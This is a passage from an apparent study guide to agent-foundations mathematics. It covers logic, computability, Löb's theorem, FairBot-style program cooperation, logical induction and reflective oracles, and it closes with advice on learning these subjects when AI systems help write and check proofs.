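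### A common core

A short core followed by one specialised branch fits this evidence better than a long list of courses. The core has four parts, each with a closed-book test, because it is easy to follow someone else's proof of Löb's theorem and still be unable to start one's own.

The first topic to learn is first-order logic up to the compactness theorem, and learners can test themselves by building a nonstandard model of PA. The construction takes only a few lines, so they should also explain why induction does not exclude the infinite elements, and how a model of PA can contain a "proof" of a contradiction. The chicken rule and the failures of the Gaifman condition will make little sense to a learner who does not understand the second point.

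The second part is computability, which Garrabrant's exercises test. They come in three sets, on topological fixed points, diagonalisation and iteration. The thirteen diagonalisation exercises start with Cantor's theorem, go on to the halting problem, the diagonal lemma and the theorems of Gödel, Löb and Tarski, and end with the question of how all of these are related.

1. Show that no computable function f turns strings into programs so that each f(s) answers "yes" or "no" on every string, and every computable yes-or-no function appears as some f(s). If there were such an f, let g(s) be the opposite of the answer that f(s) gives on s. Then g is computable, so it is f(t) for some t, and g(t) is the opposite of itself.
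2. Deduce that no program decides halting. Suppose one did. For each program r, let f(r) be the function that answers "yes" on s exactly when r halts on s. With the halting program, f(r) is computable. Given any computable yes-or-no function h, we can write a program that computes h(s), halts if the answer is "yes", and otherwise loops for ever. So every h appears as some f(r), which contradicts the first exercise.

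A later exercise is to write a program that applies a given function to its own source code, for example to print that code backwards. Anyone who can write such a program has understood the recursion theorem.

The third part is incompleteness, and the test is to prove Löb's theorem unaided, with a reason for every line. Readers' posted solutions to Garrabrant's exercises show where people go wrong. One solver kept "proving" that PA proves its own inconsistency, and traced the mistake to treating D1, a rule about theorems, as the sentence φ → □φ. Another tried to define a self-referential sentence by writing the sentence's own code number into it, which is circular because the number doesn't exist until the sentence is complete. A third got stuck on the exercise about Gödel's second theorem because the standard proof uses the derivability conditions, which Garrabrant lists only in the next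 exercise. It's easier to do the two in reverse order. The bibliography of *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) lists a work by J. Bailitis on Löb's theorem in the proof assistant Coq, for readers who want a proof with every step filled in.

The last part is a first taste of provability logic: working out a match that involves FairBot by going through the chain of worlds. A good opponent is CupodBot with an unbounded search, which cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects. Write f for "FairBot cooperates" and c for "CupodBot cooperates". Then

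- f ↔ □c
- c ↔ ¬□¬f.

The table gives the answer, along with the match between two CupodBots.

| World | FairBot, CupodBot | CupodBot, CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, D | D, D |
| 1 and above | D, C | D, D |

So FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, the same outcome that Duclaux and colleagues proved for bounded searches. The last column surprises most people because two programs that cooperate by default both defect. A learner who understands FairBot should be able to explain this result. Let φ be "both defect". If PA proves φ, each program finds a proof that the other defects, and so defects. PA therefore proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

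Few people have said how long any of this takes. Someone asked in the comments on *Fixed Point Exercises* how long a decent programmer with basic algebra and two free hours a day would need to understand a technical MIRI paper. A reader replied that they had fit this description at the beginning of the year and could now make their way through logical induction. Wentworth, whose programme is much broader, took five or six years to get through most of it, including some of high school and all of college.

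### Four branches

After the core, a learner can already read the work on the five-and-ten problem. Other topics need more preparation.

Studying cooperation between programs requires learning the rest of provability logic and then the theory of proof lengths, which many of the open problems concern. A good first project is the small computation Levine suggests, a bounded proof search in a weak system. It is an open question whether the search limit needed for cooperation grows polynomially with the length of the agents' descriptions, and repeating the computation for a family of agents would give early evidence.

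To study successor trust, a reader should learn the arithmetical hierarchy and reflection principles before ordinals. A good test of understanding is to explain why the argument that shows the simple waterfall is inconsistent does not apply to Fallenstein's sequence of theories. Logical induction should also be learned early, since Demski's current work on trust relies on it. Inaccessible cardinals can wait until the reader wants to work on reflection in a theorem prover.

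Work on logical uncertainty requires measure-theoretic probability and some experience with time-limited computation. Designing a trader is useful preparation for the proofs about logical induction. Suppose a market always prices "φ and ψ" at least 5 cents above φ. Every day, a trader can sell one share of "φ and ψ" and buy one of φ. Whenever "φ and ψ" is true, φ is also true, so the trader never loses money on the payouts and keeps at least 5 cents a day. The student then has to turn this into a legal strategy, in which the number of shares rises gradually with the price difference. Work on the probability predicate also requires Kakutani's theorem.

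So does anyone who wants to study embedded agents with reflective oracles. This branch also requires game theory and the theory of reinforcement learning, for which Kosoy's list is a better guide than any of MIRI's. One test is to work out how the two oracle-using agents play Matching Pennies if the payoffs are changed so that the Matcher wins 1 when both choose heads but only ½ when both choose tails. The Matcher now prefers heads whenever the Mismatcher chooses heads with probability above ⅓. By the same reasoning as in the original game, the Matcher still chooses heads with probability ½, but the Mismatcher now chooses heads with probability ⅓.

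### Learning logic when AI writes the proofs

All the older advice assumes that the researcher will write the proofs. Levine distinguishes "artisanal" mathematicians, whose proofs are written by and for humans, from "industrial" ones, who work with AI systems and often produce proofs that a machine can check. Duclaux and colleagues took the industrial approach and left most of the Lean code to AI agents, but not the definitions or theorem statements.

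This makes long routine proofs a poor use of a beginner's time, but it makes understanding a theorem's exact statement more important. Levine gives the example of an AI tool that returns a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician intended. A proof checker cannot detect this, because the proof is valid. Research on agents has many statements that look alike but differ in strength. For example, "For every n, PA proves ψ(n)" is weaker than "PA proves that ψ(n) holds for every n", and the consistency of Fallenstein's theories depends on the difference. Similarly, a machine-checked theorem about FairBot's unbounded search does not show how long a real search has to be.

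AI systems can also find errors that people have missed. In 2026, while Levine was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check a list of open problems, the model found a gap in Critch's published argument for the bounded version of Löb's theorem and suggested a fix. Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. The gap in the argument is the fault behind the "repaired cooperation argument" in Levine's open problem. Anyone who wanted to apply the theorem would have needed to understand why it has that hypothesis, because publication in a respectable journal did not guarantee that the proof was complete.

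The four tests in the core are therefore best done without an AI's help, since they are meant to show what the learner understands. For research problems, the advice is to use an AI's help. Levine suggests picking a problem in a familiar language and reducing it to the simplest interesting case. The AI Safety Formalization Atlas, a collection that Mario Brčić maintains, publishes machine-checked proofs and verdicts on attempted solutions to Levine's problems, so a newcomer without a supervisor can still find out whether a proof is right.
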